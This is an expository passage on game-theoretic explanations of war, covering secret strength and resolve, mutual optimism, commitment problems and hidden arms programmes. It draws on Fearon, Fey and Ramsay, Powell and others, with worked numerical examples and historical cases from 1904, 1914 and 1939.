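Suppose first that both sides know the odds but not each other's costs. An arbitrator can then propose dividing the prize according to the odds, which in the $100 example means $50 each. Both players accept, because neither can expect more than $50 from a war, however little it minds the cost. But if a side's costs might be as low as zero, any procedure that guarantees peace must give it an expected share equal to its known chance of winning, whatever its costs really are. A more resolved side can therefore do better than a less resolved one only if there is some risk of war.

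Now suppose both sides know the costs but not each other's strength. Each player in the $100 example is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two players of the same type have even odds, and a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong player doesn't know which type it faces, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%. If war costs each player $10, a strong player will not accept less than $55.

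If war costs each player $10, two strong players together require $110, but only $100 is available. A procedure that guarantees peace has to satisfy both, and it can't make up the difference by giving weak players less, because they would then pretend to be strong. No procedure can therefore guarantee peace unless a third party adds $10. If war costs each player $20, however, a strong player requires only $45, and an even split works for everyone.

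Fey and Ramsay's general condition is the previous section's condition for an empty bargaining range, applied to the strongest type of each side. Some bargaining procedure guarantees peace if and only if the chances of winning that these two types expect add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of war. This is why secrets about strength are harder to overcome by bargaining than secrets about costs. If both sides know the odds, their chances of winning add up to 1 even if their costs are secret. If strength is secret, each side's strongest type expects that it may be facing a weaker opponent, so their expected chances can add up to much more than 1. Fey and Ramsay mention the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as an example. Few people doubted that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well the Israeli army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

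The same test applies to the two-type model from earlier, in which A gambles whenever q is below 0.6. Any peaceful procedure has to give B 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A. A expects 0.5 − 0.3q from a war, which is more than 0.4 when q is below one third, so no procedure can guarantee peace in that range. When q is between one third and 0.6, an arbitrator could prevent the war by imposing the safe terms unless one side objected. But A would first have to agree to arbitration. If q is 0.5, A expects 0.4 from the arbitrator and 0.45 from making its own low offer, so it has a reason to refuse.

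Secrets about costs can therefore still lead to war in practice. A well-designed procedure can deal with them more easily, but states can choose a different procedure. In the earlier example, where only B's costs were secret, A accepted a 25% risk of war.

### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of a war caused by concealed strength is the Russo-Japanese War. In 1903 the two governments exchanged proposals about Korea and Manchuria. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, and almost all historians who have closely studied the case agree that its government did not want war for its own sake. The Tsar and his advisers weren't eager to fight either, because they thought a war in Asia would divert resources from more important places. But they made no real concessions. Like most European observers, they were confident of a Russian victory, and they did not believe Japan would dare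 to attack.

The Japanese chief of staff gave his estimate of even odds on 4 February 1904, at the imperial council that decided on war. Few senior figures in Japan seem to have been much more confident, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its position at sea.

Much of the disagreement arose because Japan knew things that Russia did not. Japan's intelligence service was far better than Russia's, and had given the army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which the army used to plan an effective offensive. Japanese leaders also knew more than European governments did about what a decade of reform, training and investment had done for their army, which had little experience of major war. The main exception was Britain, Japan's new ally.

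If Japan could have convinced Russia that the odds were close to even, it might have obtained the compromise it wanted. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, since Japan would have made the same claims about a bad one. A detailed account of how Japan planned to win would have been more persuasive, but it would also have let Russia prepare. The chief of staff's estimate depended on attacking at once, so trying to convince Russia could have worsened Japan's odds.

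This explains Japan's silence well, but it doesn't fully explain Russia's confidence. A rational government aware of how little it knew about the Japanese army should not have been almost certain of beating it, and Japan's refusal to give way should have raised further doubts. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, wrote that many Russians looked down on the Japanese military. Nish thought their scorn might have come from deliberate Japanese secrecy, but it also resembles the irrational optimism Blainey described.

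Fearon raised a similar doubt about his own theory. If secrets about strength were often important, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should have concluded that their rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way, although they very often changed their minds about a rival's resolve. He suggested that disagreements about strength might owe more to bounded rationality than to secrets.

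### July 1914

The secrets in Fearon's other main case were about resolve. In July 1914 Germany secretly supported Austria's plan to crush Serbia, hoping that Russia would stay out. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders expected Russia to give one whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

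Germany was also hiding its position. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that if people learned how strongly Germany backed Austria, his country would look like the aggressor. He could then lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion further against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and pretended to support British proposals for a mediation conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then, Austria and Germany had taken steps that made it harder to back down.

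The case shows both incentives. German leaders discounted true Russian warnings because a bluffing government would have given the same ones, and Britain did not give a clear warning in time partly because Germany had concealed how serious the situation was. The case is weaker evidence that secrets alone caused the war, because German leaders also feared that Russia would become much stronger in the following years. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to take risks.

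### When talk and better information help

Recent theory covers reassurance as well as threats. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model two groups whose members meet in each generation and choose between peace and conflict. Each group is permanently either normal or bad. Bad groups always choose conflict, while normal ones prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it too. Nobody knows the other group's type, and people remember only one past meeting, sometimes wrongly. Before each meeting, the older of the two people can pay to send the other a private message of reassurance.

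In this model, free messages achieve nothing, for much the same reason as in Fearon's. Every sender, even one who plans to attack, wants the other side to be peaceful. A message can help if the sender has to give something up to send it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov report that normal groups send such messages only after a bad experience, and that bad groups copy them just often enough to keep the receiver unsure. These messages make new conflicts between normal groups less likely. They do not shorten conflicts already under way, because those end only when someone mistakes an attack for a peaceful act. If people made this mistake one time in ten, a conflict would last ten periods on average.

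The results change if messages sometimes leak. A publicly known success can lead to lasting peace, because later generations treat it as a reason to trust each other, while a publicly known failure can lead to lasting conflict. Even very rare leaks can produce either outcome, depending on how later generations respond to what they learn. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour private channels unless there is good reason to think the public will respond to one success with trust.

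A step in this preprint's main proof appears to be wrong. By the preprint's own formula, people who had a good experience should gain more from sending a message than people who had a bad experience, because they are more likely to be dealing with a normal group. The claim that only people who had a bad experience send messages therefore needs a better argument, and some of the results about when conflicts start rely on that claim.

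In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) consider what happens when governments understand their own interests better. In their model, two parties escalate until one concedes or a disaster occurs at a point neither can predict. A party that concedes gets 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus whatever it gains by prevailing. If there is a disaster, both get nothing. Each party has only a private estimate of what it would gain, and uses it to decide how long to hold out.

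More accurate estimates make peace more likely when the two parties start out alike. If each party's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, Sorokin and Winter's equilibrium formula implies that someone concedes before a disaster about 84% of the time. If the parties become better informed, so that their estimates range from 0 to 1 with the same average, this rises to about 87%. Parties that learn they have little to gain concede earlier, while those that learn they have a lot to gain hold out longer. The first effect is larger because one concession is enough to end the confrontation. Higher stakes make peace less likely. If every estimate in the second case rose by 0.5, the chance of a peaceful end would fall to about 73%.

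A small improvement in only one party's information also helps if the two start out alike, but it can make disaster more likely if they do not. Sorokin and Winter also assume that the parties' gains are unrelated, that what each learns stays private, and that neither can offer the other a compromise. Their result is about what a party knows of its own stakes and may not apply to news about relative strength. In the earlier example of the new weapon, news that reached both countries pushed their estimates further apart.

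## Whether two rational sides can both choose to fight out of optimism

A confident government that finds its rival just as ready to fight should ask what the rival knows, because that readiness suggests the rival has favorable secret information of its own. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that two rational sides who reason this way can't both choose war out of optimism. Slantchev and Tarar replied in 2011, and the debate has continued since. Neither pair denies that leaders can be foolishly optimistic, but they disagree about whether Blainey's explanation also works for leaders who draw the right conclusions from what they see.

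### A game with two dice

Fey and Ramsay begin with a simple game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They then say at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, they compare dice. The player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie gives both 0. Each also loses a small amount, less than 1/6, for playing. If either declines, both get nothing. Agreeing to play stands for choosing war, and a high roll stands for a secret that improves a country's chances, such as good troops or reliable allies.

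Suppose Alice thinks only about her own die. With a 4, she beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6 before the cost, just enough to make playing worthwhile. With a 3, she expects to lose 1/6. So she plays with a 4, 5 or 6, and Bob does the same.

But Alice's decision matters only if Bob agrees to play, and he won't if he has a 1, 2 or 3, so she should work out her chances against a 4, 5 or 6. Against those numbers a 4 can only tie or lose, so she stops playing with it, and so does Bob. Against a 5 or 6, a 5 can only tie or lose, so both stop playing with that too. Each would now play only with a 6, but two players with a 6 are certain to tie and pay the cost for nothing, so neither plays at all.

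The table shows what Alice expects to gain at each stage, before the cost.

| Bob's possible numbers | Alice has a 4 | Alice has a 5 | Alice has a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | +1/6 | +1/2 | +5/6 |
| 4 to 6 | −2/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| 5 or 6 | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

(A 5 is already a bad roll in the second row, because the cost turns an even bet into a losing one.)

A player who rolls a 6 has good reason to be optimistic at first, since a 6 beats five of the six numbers the other player could have rolled. The player can't reasonably stay optimistic after learning that the other player also wants to play.

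### The theorem

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same thing happens in every game that meets these conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior, and each draws every conclusion that its information supports.
- War costs both sides something, and both know that a settlement would waste less.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm, so either can secure peace by choosing to settle.
- The terms of the settlement can depend on the facts, including secret ones, but not on which side chose to settle.
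- Both sides know when a war is happening.

No such game has an equilibrium in which war occurs. The proof resembles the proof of Aumann's theorem. Consider all the situations in which the two sides would fight. Let p1 and p2 be their average chances of winning across those situations, r1 and r2 their average shares in a settlement, and c1 and c2 their average costs of war. Each side could have settled instead, so it fights only if it expects at least as much from war:

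p1 − c1 ≥ r1 and p2 − c2 ≥ r2.

Adding the two conditions gives p1 + p2 ≥ r1 + r2 + c1 + c2. The chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares in the settlement, so the condition becomes 1 ≥ 1 + c1 + c2, which is impossible if war is costly.

Economists had already proved similar results about trade. According to these "no-trade theorems", it can't be common knowledge between two rational people that both will gain from trading a risky asset. A buyer who sees that the seller is eager to sell should wonder why. In these theorems, each person compares the asset with something of known value. Fey and Ramsay extend the argument to cases where the alternative's value is also uncertain, because neither side knows exactly what a settlement would give it.

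Fey and Ramsay chose their conditions on how a war starts to rule out causes of war other than optimism. Suppose there are no secrets, the odds are even, and war costs each side 0.2 of the prize. If one side stands firm while the other negotiates, the firm side gets everything. If both negotiate, they split the prize. Standing firm is better whatever the other side does, since it brings 1 instead of 0.5 against a negotiator and 0.3 instead of 0 against a firm opponent. Both sides therefore stand firm and fight, but not because of optimism. The condition that the terms of a settlement don't depend on who negotiates excludes such cases.

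Leaders don't always reason as well as the players in the dice game, so Fey and Ramsay also consider some who reason badly. Suppose that advisers always tell a leader when the army is in good condition and say nothing when it isn't. A rational leader would infer from their silence that the army is not in good condition, but a busy or wishful one might not. The theorem still holds for many leaders of this kind, including some who ignore bad news.

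It can fail if a leader wrongly rules out the truth or counts the same good possibility twice. The second happens in another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, where four possible situations have probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8, and country 1 would win a war in situations 2 and 4. Country 1 knows the truth in situation 2, but in situation 1 it thinks the truth is 1 or 2, and in situation 3 it thinks the truth is 2 or 3. It therefore puts its chance of winning at 60% in both situations where it would lose. Country 2 can't tell situations 1, 2 and 3 apart, so it puts its own chance at 4/7, or about 57%. The two estimates add up to about 117%, and war can follow if its total cost is less than about 17% of the prize.

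Fey and Ramsay also show that a model with imperfect reasoners can be rewritten as one in which both sides reason perfectly but start from different beliefs, and vice versa. They accept that different starting beliefs can lead to war. The theorem therefore does not refute Smith and Stam, whose model gives the rivals different starting beliefs.

### Whether one side can secure peace

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that either side can secure peace by itself. In one of their examples, neither side has secrets, the odds are even, and war would cost each side 0.25, so each expects 0.25 from fighting. The only settlement available gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, so B would rather fight. But under Fey and Ramsay's rules, A can choose the settlement and B has to accept it. The rules therefore prevent a war that B wants, for reasons unrelated to optimism or pessimism.

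Alice can refuse the bet, and Bob can't force her to take it or penalize her for refusing. War is importantly different, because a state that wants to avoid it has to offer terms its rival prefers to fighting. Japan did not need Russia's consent to start a war in 1904. Slantchev and Tarar (2010) point out in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* that if one state could secure peace alone, the United States could have won the later part of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

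Crises also differ from bets in what each side wants the other to believe. A gambler with a good hand wants to hide it, but reveals some confidence by agreeing to bet. In a crisis, strong and weak states alike usually want to look strong, so standing firm is weaker evidence of strength than agreeing to a bet is of a good hand.

Fey and Ramsay had also argued that if two countries on the brink of war had a hotline, at least one would want to call with an offer that the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar test this idea with a model in which A is content with the status quo and can make another offer every time B decides to fight. In this model A never gives up anything, even if both sides know that B would do well in a war, because A can always prevent the war with another worthless offer. B's threats have force only if a refusal at some point leads to war.

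Slantchev and Tarar also test the condition that the settlement doesn't depend on who chose it. Suppose that A gains a small advantage, e, if it stands firm and B gives way. B fights with probability q, and A then loses an amount L compared with settling. A stands firm if

(1 − q)e > qL,

which means that q must be less than e / (e + L). If the advantage is 0.01 and the loss is 0.1, A stands firm as long as it thinks the chance of war is below about 9%.

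Slantchev and Tarar say that the no-war result breaks down here, but only gradually. The risk of war that A will accept shrinks towards zero as the advantage does, so a tiny change in the assumption creates only a small risk. They also claim that the result has nothing to do with beliefs. That is true of their version, in which only B has a secret, because A's choice then matters only if B would fight, and whenever B prefers war to the settlement, A must prefer the settlement. But beliefs do matter in the dice game, where Alice would play a 6 against a 4 or 5 and refuses only because she realises Bob wouldn't play with those numbers.

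Slantchev and Tarar base their own account of how optimism leads to war on the model behind the two-type example in the previous section. There, A offers 0.3 if it thinks B is strong with probability below 0.6, and a strong B refuses that offer. They call A optimistic when it is confident enough to offer 0.3, and B optimistic when it is strong. War then happens if and only if both are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar also consider the war a mutual act, because A could have prevented it by offering 0.6 and B by accepting 0.3.

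Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of example. Once B refuses 0.3, A knows that B is strong and would gladly offer 0.6. On their view, the war happens only because the rules don't allow A a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A learns less from a refusal if B has more than two possible types. Suppose that war costs each side 0.1 and that B's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.2. A's best single offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A puts the probability that it faces the strongest type at 37.5%. If A could then unexpectedly make one more offer, it would risk war again, because it would expect about 0.43 from offering 0.4, which only the strongest type would refuse, but only 0.35 from offering 0.65, which both remaining types would accept.

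### War without mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that the optimism in the two-type example isn't mutual, because only A is unsure, while B knows the true odds and is correct to be confident. They also call the definition of A's optimism circular, because if A counts as optimistic whenever it makes the risky offer, optimism leads to war by definition.

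This criticism seems fair, because the definition depends on the cost of war as well as on what A believes about B. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is strong. If war costs each side 0.1, A makes the safe offer and counts as pessimistic. If war costs each side 0.01, A makes the risky offer and counts as optimistic, although its opinion of B's strength hasn't changed.

Fey and Ramsay then drop the assumption that either side can secure peace. In their new games, either country can start a war by itself, and each has information the other lacks. The winner's curse, a problem in auctions, helps explain what follows. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, but each makes its own estimate of how much oil there is. The company with the highest estimate is likely to win, and that estimate is probably too high. A careful bidder therefore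 estimates the field's value on the assumption that its own bid will win, since the bid matters only in that case.

In the dice game, Alice's choice matters only if Bob agrees to play, which is bad news about his die. But if either country can start a war alone, a country's choice matters only if its rival does not attack, which may be good news because a rival that holds back may be weak. The same reasoning can therefore encourage war as well as prevent it.

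One of Fey and Ramsay's examples involves a new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to have the weapon, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither. The table shows a country's chance of winning against each kind of rival.

| Country has | Rival has weapon | Rival has defence | Rival has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 50% | 30% | 90% | 57% |
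| Defence | 70% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

The peaceful settlement gives each country half the prize, or 0.5, and war costs each 0.05. A country that has the weapon or the defence, and knows only its own secret, expects about 0.52 from war, so both types count as optimistic. But only countries with the weapon attack. Each country knows that a rival with the weapon will attack anyway, so its own choice matters only if the rival has the defence or nothing. Against those two, a country with the weapon has an average chance of 60%, so it attacks. A country with the defence has only an even chance against them, because its advantage is only over rivals with the weapon, so it prefers to settle.

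Two countries with the defence are therefore both optimistic but stay at peace. A country with the weapon attacks one that has neither, even though the victim is pessimistic. In this example, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

War can happen even when both sides are pessimistic. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, two-thirds of countries are sound and one-third have a hidden weakness. Two countries of the same type each have a 50% chance of winning, and a sound country beats a weak one 65% of the time. A sound country's average chance is therefore 55%. If war lowers a country's payoff by 0.1, a sound country expects 0.45 from fighting, less than the 0.5 it would get from peace. But if it expects every sound rival to attack, war with those rivals will happen whatever it does, so its choice matters only against a weak rival. Fighting a weak rival is worth 0.65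 − 0.1 = 0.55, so sound countries attack, and war occurs in eight out of nine cases.

This result should be treated with some caution, because the game also has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, and sound countries do better in that one. They fight in the other equilibrium only because they expect their rivals to. Their fighting looks more like a failure to coordinate than a failure to judge relative strength. The example with the new weapon doesn't have this problem, because it has only one equilibrium.

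Fey and Ramsay also prove a general result for games in which the peace terms are fixed and either side can start a war. If neither side chooses at random, any equilibrium with war includes some war in which at least one side isn't optimistic. If any possible type of either country is optimistic, the two sides can't be certain of peace.

Similar results hold when the two sides bargain over the terms. Suppose war costs each player only $5 in the version of the $100 example where both players' strength is secret. A strong player's war value is then $60, and a weak player's is $30. The two war values add up to more than $100 only when both players are strong. But Fey and Ramsay show that when A makes a single offer, a strong B refuses whatever either type of A proposes. A strong B therefore also fights a weak A, although their war values add up to only $90.

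They also return to the game in which only B has a secret. If B is even slightly unsure of A's strength, a weak B sometimes fights, so war no longer coincides exactly with optimism. But the chance that a weak B fights falls to zero as B's uncertainty does, so Slantchev and Tarar's conclusion remains nearly true when that uncertainty is small.

In a later manuscript, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) conclude that one-sided optimism is a better marker of the risk of war than mutual optimism. Even if Blainey's evidence shows that both governments were optimistic before many wars, it doesn't show that war required both to be, so historians would also need to look for wars that only one side entered with confidence.

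### Three meanings of mutual optimism

Much of the dispute depends on what "mutual optimism" means. Suppose B is strong in the two-type example, so it has a 70% chance of winning and a war value of 0.6. The table shows what happens as A becomes more convinced that B is strong.

| Probability A gives to B being strong | Sum of estimated chances of winning | Sum of war values | A's offer to B | Result |
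|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.3 | War |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.3 | War |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.6 | Peace |

On the loosest definition, two sides are mutually optimistic if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1. All three rows meet it, including the peaceful one. Slantchev and Tarar's definition covers the two rows in which A gambles. The strict definition, which Fey and Ramsay use for bargaining, requires the war values to add up to more than the whole prize, and only the first row meets it. (They would not call even that row mutual, because B has no doubts about the odds.)

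The definitions matter most in the middle row. As the previous section showed, there are settlements here that both sides prefer to war, but A gambles on the low offer and a strong B refuses it. Whether optimism caused this war depends on the definition, but both pairs of authors would agree on A's offer, B's answer and the risk of war. They also agree that private information about strength can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay said in 2007 that other explanations based on private information were still open.

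This part of the dispute is about wording, but the strict definition is useful in practice because it separates cases in which a better bargaining procedure could guarantee peace from cases in which none could. Here, the definition applies when A puts the probability that B is strong below one third, and no procedure can guarantee peace in that same range.

Slantchev and Tarar are right that the dispute is partly about how crises work, not only about words. Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies to crises in which either side can stop the war at the last moment on terms that don't depend on who gives way. Most international crises don't seem to work like this, since a dissatisfied state can attack while its rival is still talking. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often wars happen. But it shows that a confident side should learn something from its rival's willingness to fight, though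 how much it learns depends on what else is secret.

### Several secrets, and secrets about knowledge

The political scientist Alexandre Debs (2022) has studied crises with several uncertainties at once. A second secret can make a rival's resistance harder to interpret. It doesn't undermine Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem, which allows for secrets about the odds, the costs and the settlement together.

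For example, suppose B has a 70% chance of being ordinary, a 15% chance of being strong and a 15% chance of being resolved. An ordinary B has even odds of winning and a cost of war of 0.2. A strong B has a 65% chance of winning and the same cost, and a resolved B has even odds but a cost of only 0.05. An ordinary B would accept 0.3, while a strong or resolved B would insist on 0.45. If war costs A 0.1, A does best to offer 0.3.

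If B refuses, A learns how much B wants but not why. The refusal lowers A's estimate of its own chance of winning from about 48% to 42.5%. If B's strength had been the only thing A didn't know, the estimate would have fallen to 35%. This may help explain a puzzle Fearon raised, which is why leaders who met unexpected resistance rarely concluded that their rival was stronger than they had thought. They could reasonably have attributed the resistance to resolve instead.

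Another political scientist, Thomas Chadefaux, has studied uncertainty about what the enemy knows. Such uncertainty can lead to war even when the two sides agree exactly on who would win. In a variation on the two-type example, strong and weak B are again equally likely, but B makes the only demand. If A doesn't know B's type, it puts its own chance of winning at 45%, and its war value is 0.35, so B can demand 0.65 whether it is strong or weak.

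Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that A's spies have found out B's type, and B doesn't know whether they have. A weak B could ask for 0.5, which A would accept whether or not its spies had succeeded. But asking for 0.65 gives B a higher expected payoff, 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.58, so B takes the risk. If the spies have succeeded, A knows that war is worth 0.5 to it, so it refuses the remaining 0.35 and fights.

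Both sides in this war know that B has a 40% chance of winning, so neither is optimistic under any of the three definitions. B's mistake is about what A knows. A could try to prevent the war by telling B what its spies have learned, but A would gain by making the same claim even if its spies had found nothing, and offering proof might expose them.

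## The view that shifting power matters more than misjudged power

Powell argues that war can break out between two sides that have no secrets, agree exactly on who would win, and both prefer some settlement to fighting. He attributes this to a commitment problem. If one side expects to grow stronger, it will later want better terms, and it can't credibly promise now not to demand them. The other side may therefore attack while it still has the advantage, which political scientists call preventive war.

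### A two-year example

Suppose A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets the whole $200, and a war next year would decide who gets the second $100. Either war would cost each side $10. Both know that A has an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year.

A expects 0.8 × $200 − $10 = $150 from fighting now, and B expects 0.2 × $200 − $10 = $30. Peace would save them $20 in total, so both would prefer a deal that gave A $160 and B $40. But B can hand over at most $100 this year, so A would have to get the other $60 next year. By then B could expect 0.8 × $100 − $10 = $70 from a war and would not accept less. A can therefore count on at most $100 + $30 = $130 from peace, so it attacks.

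Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power, measured by what it could secure by fighting, grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives its war value. In the example, B's war value grows by $40 and the surplus is only $20. If A's chance of winning fell to 50% instead of 20%, B's war value would grow by only $10. A could then get up to $160 from peace, so it would not attack.

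Debs (2024) points out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that the rising side's starting point also matters. Suppose B's chance of winning rises by 50 percentage points. If it rises from 20% to 70%, A expects $150 from war and at most $140 from peace, so it attacks. If it rises from 40% to 90%, A expects $110 from war and could get $120 from peace. The same growth is more dangerous when the rising side starts weaker, because A then has more to gain from an immediate war.

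### Other ways to lose an advantage

Powell finds the same mechanism in situations that look quite different. Suppose whichever side attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. Each side expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the prize from attacking first, so together they want more than the whole prize. Both sides are right about their chances if they strike first, though it looks like optimism because those chances add up to 120%. A side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

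Some concessions also shift power, as when the disputed land has military value. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon showed that a state may still make such concessions, even though each one leads to further demands. If every concession is small and changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side can keep asking for just as much as its rival will give up without a fight. War becomes possible when one more piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would shift the odds sharply. In one version of the model, Powell finds that war requires a shift of at least 25 percentage points if fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize.

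Even when power isn't shifting, a state may prefer war because deterring an enemy costs money every year. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed deterrence would work but doubted the country could afford it forever.

### Powell's case against explanations based on secrets

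Powell accepts that secrets are common and sometimes important, but he thinks they explain long wars poorly. Battles and rejected offers reveal strength, so a war that began over a disagreement about strength should end fairly soon. Most wars between states are fairly short. According to the figures Powell cites, 78 such wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon observed that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. A commitment problem could still keep them fighting, because a temporarily weak government can promise rebels self-rule and take it back once it recovers.

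Powell also thinks that explaining war by states' private information gets some cases wrong, because in those cases better information brought war closer. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its rival required for peace would concede it, however much that was.

Britain's behaviour before the Second World War doesn't fit this pattern. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became more confident that they understood his aims and less willing to satisfy them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

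Hitler may have misjudged Britain instead. On 25 August 1939 he cancelled the attack on Poland less than four hours after ordering it, having learned that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On the eve of the actual invasion, he still expected Britain and France not to strike. Powell doubts that Hitler would have started the Polish crisis in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm. But in the summer of 1940 Hitler attacked Britain even though it was clearly refusing to give way. Powell concludes that Hitler's misjudgement affected the timing of the war, but that he was willing to fight Britain eventually.

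This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence from 1940 is limited. Germany was already at war and had just defeated France, so Hitler's choice then doesn't show what he would have done in peacetime with a better estimate of British resolve. The case also fits poorly with Powell's own theory. His and Fearon's models predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Germany and Japan as weak, rising states that went to war. Hitler expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945, which gave him a reason to wait. His hope that Britain would back down helps explain why he went to war in 1939 instead.

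### Why learning may be slow

In several later models, private information could sustain a long war. In Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020), a government doesn't know how strong the rebels are, and the rebels weaken as they fight. The war can be long, with periods of fighting between settlement offers. The risk of war can rise if the government becomes better at keeping promises or less uncertain about the rebels' strength.

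Rivals may also learn slowly because they stop making informative offers. Earlier models assumed that a side would offer a little more each time and learn from each refusal. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011), two sides can fight and bargain at any moment, and they stand firm instead of gradually conceding more. In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils (2018) consider a side that is unsure how much its enemy wants to conquer. If the two sides bargain while fighting, the war does not fully reveal this.

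Uncertainty about several matters at once can have a similar effect. In Debs's model, a strong country hopes that a weak one lacks the capabilities to survive the first battle, while the weak country hopes that the strong one lacks the resolve to continue after it. If the weak country survives, the strong country was wrong about its capabilities but may still lack the resolve to keep fighting. Debs uses the model to explain how both the United States and Japan could see a path to victory in the Pacific War of 1941–1945.

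Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* combines private information with a commitment problem. Suppose a rebel group shows it would accept $40, and the government then lowers its offer to $30. If the government can't commit not to do this, the rebels have a reason to hide their willingness to settle. Fearon finds that a long period of fighting without serious offers can then be the best either side can do.

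These models answer the claim that secrets can't explain long wars, but they don't show that secrets prolonged any particular one. To explain a ten-year insurgency this way, a historian would have to identify something important that ten years of fighting had not revealed. Secrets alone may also not be enough to start a war. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) find that two sides with private information can reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counteroffers if the dissatisfied side isn't too impatient. A leader who is weak at home might be too impatient, and so might a state that can gain by striking quickly.

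Shifting power does not easily explain why many wars end in negotiated settlements. If state A attacks state B because B will grow stronger, it is unclear why A would stop before destroying B, since B might recover and start growing again. Blainey thought that a theory of war should also explain peace, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the existing theories of commitment problems did not.

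### A laboratory test

The political scientist Kai Quek (2017) tested both explanations in laboratory experiments, where he could control what the participants knew and whether power shifted between them. The commitment problem sharply increased how often they fought. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

This result supports Powell's view that shifting power can cause conflict even without private information. It is weaker evidence that private information is unimportant, because the comparison took place under shifting power, when many pairs already had a reason to fight. Private information might matter more when power is stable. The participants also knew how power would change, whereas real governments have to guess.

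### When the shift itself is hidden

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro noted that large shifts in power often come from a decision to arm, not from economic growth. A rival can't deter economic growth, but it can threaten to attack a country that starts a weapons programme. If the rival is sure to see the programme in time, the threat works and there is no war.

In a simplified example, B can start a programme that A may not notice. If A leaves it alone, B gains 0.25 after paying for the programme and A loses 0.3. If A attacks, any programme ends and A loses 0.1. B loses 0.2, or 0.25 if it had paid for a programme. A would rather attack than let a programme succeed, so B won't start one if A is sure to notice.

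Now suppose A would detect a programme only 20% of the time. If A attacked only when it had evidence, B would gain 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average by arming, so it would arm. If A always attacked, B would have no reason to arm, and A would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. B arms about 38% of the time, and when A sees nothing, it attacks 75% of the time. Two-thirds of these attacks happen when B isn't arming.

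If war cost A only 0.05, this share would rise to five-sixths, because A would attack on weaker suspicions. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their model: the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. But detection doesn't have to be perfect to keep the peace. In the example, B has nothing to gain from arming if A would detect a programme at least half the time. (A later section considers preventive attacks on a leader in AI.)

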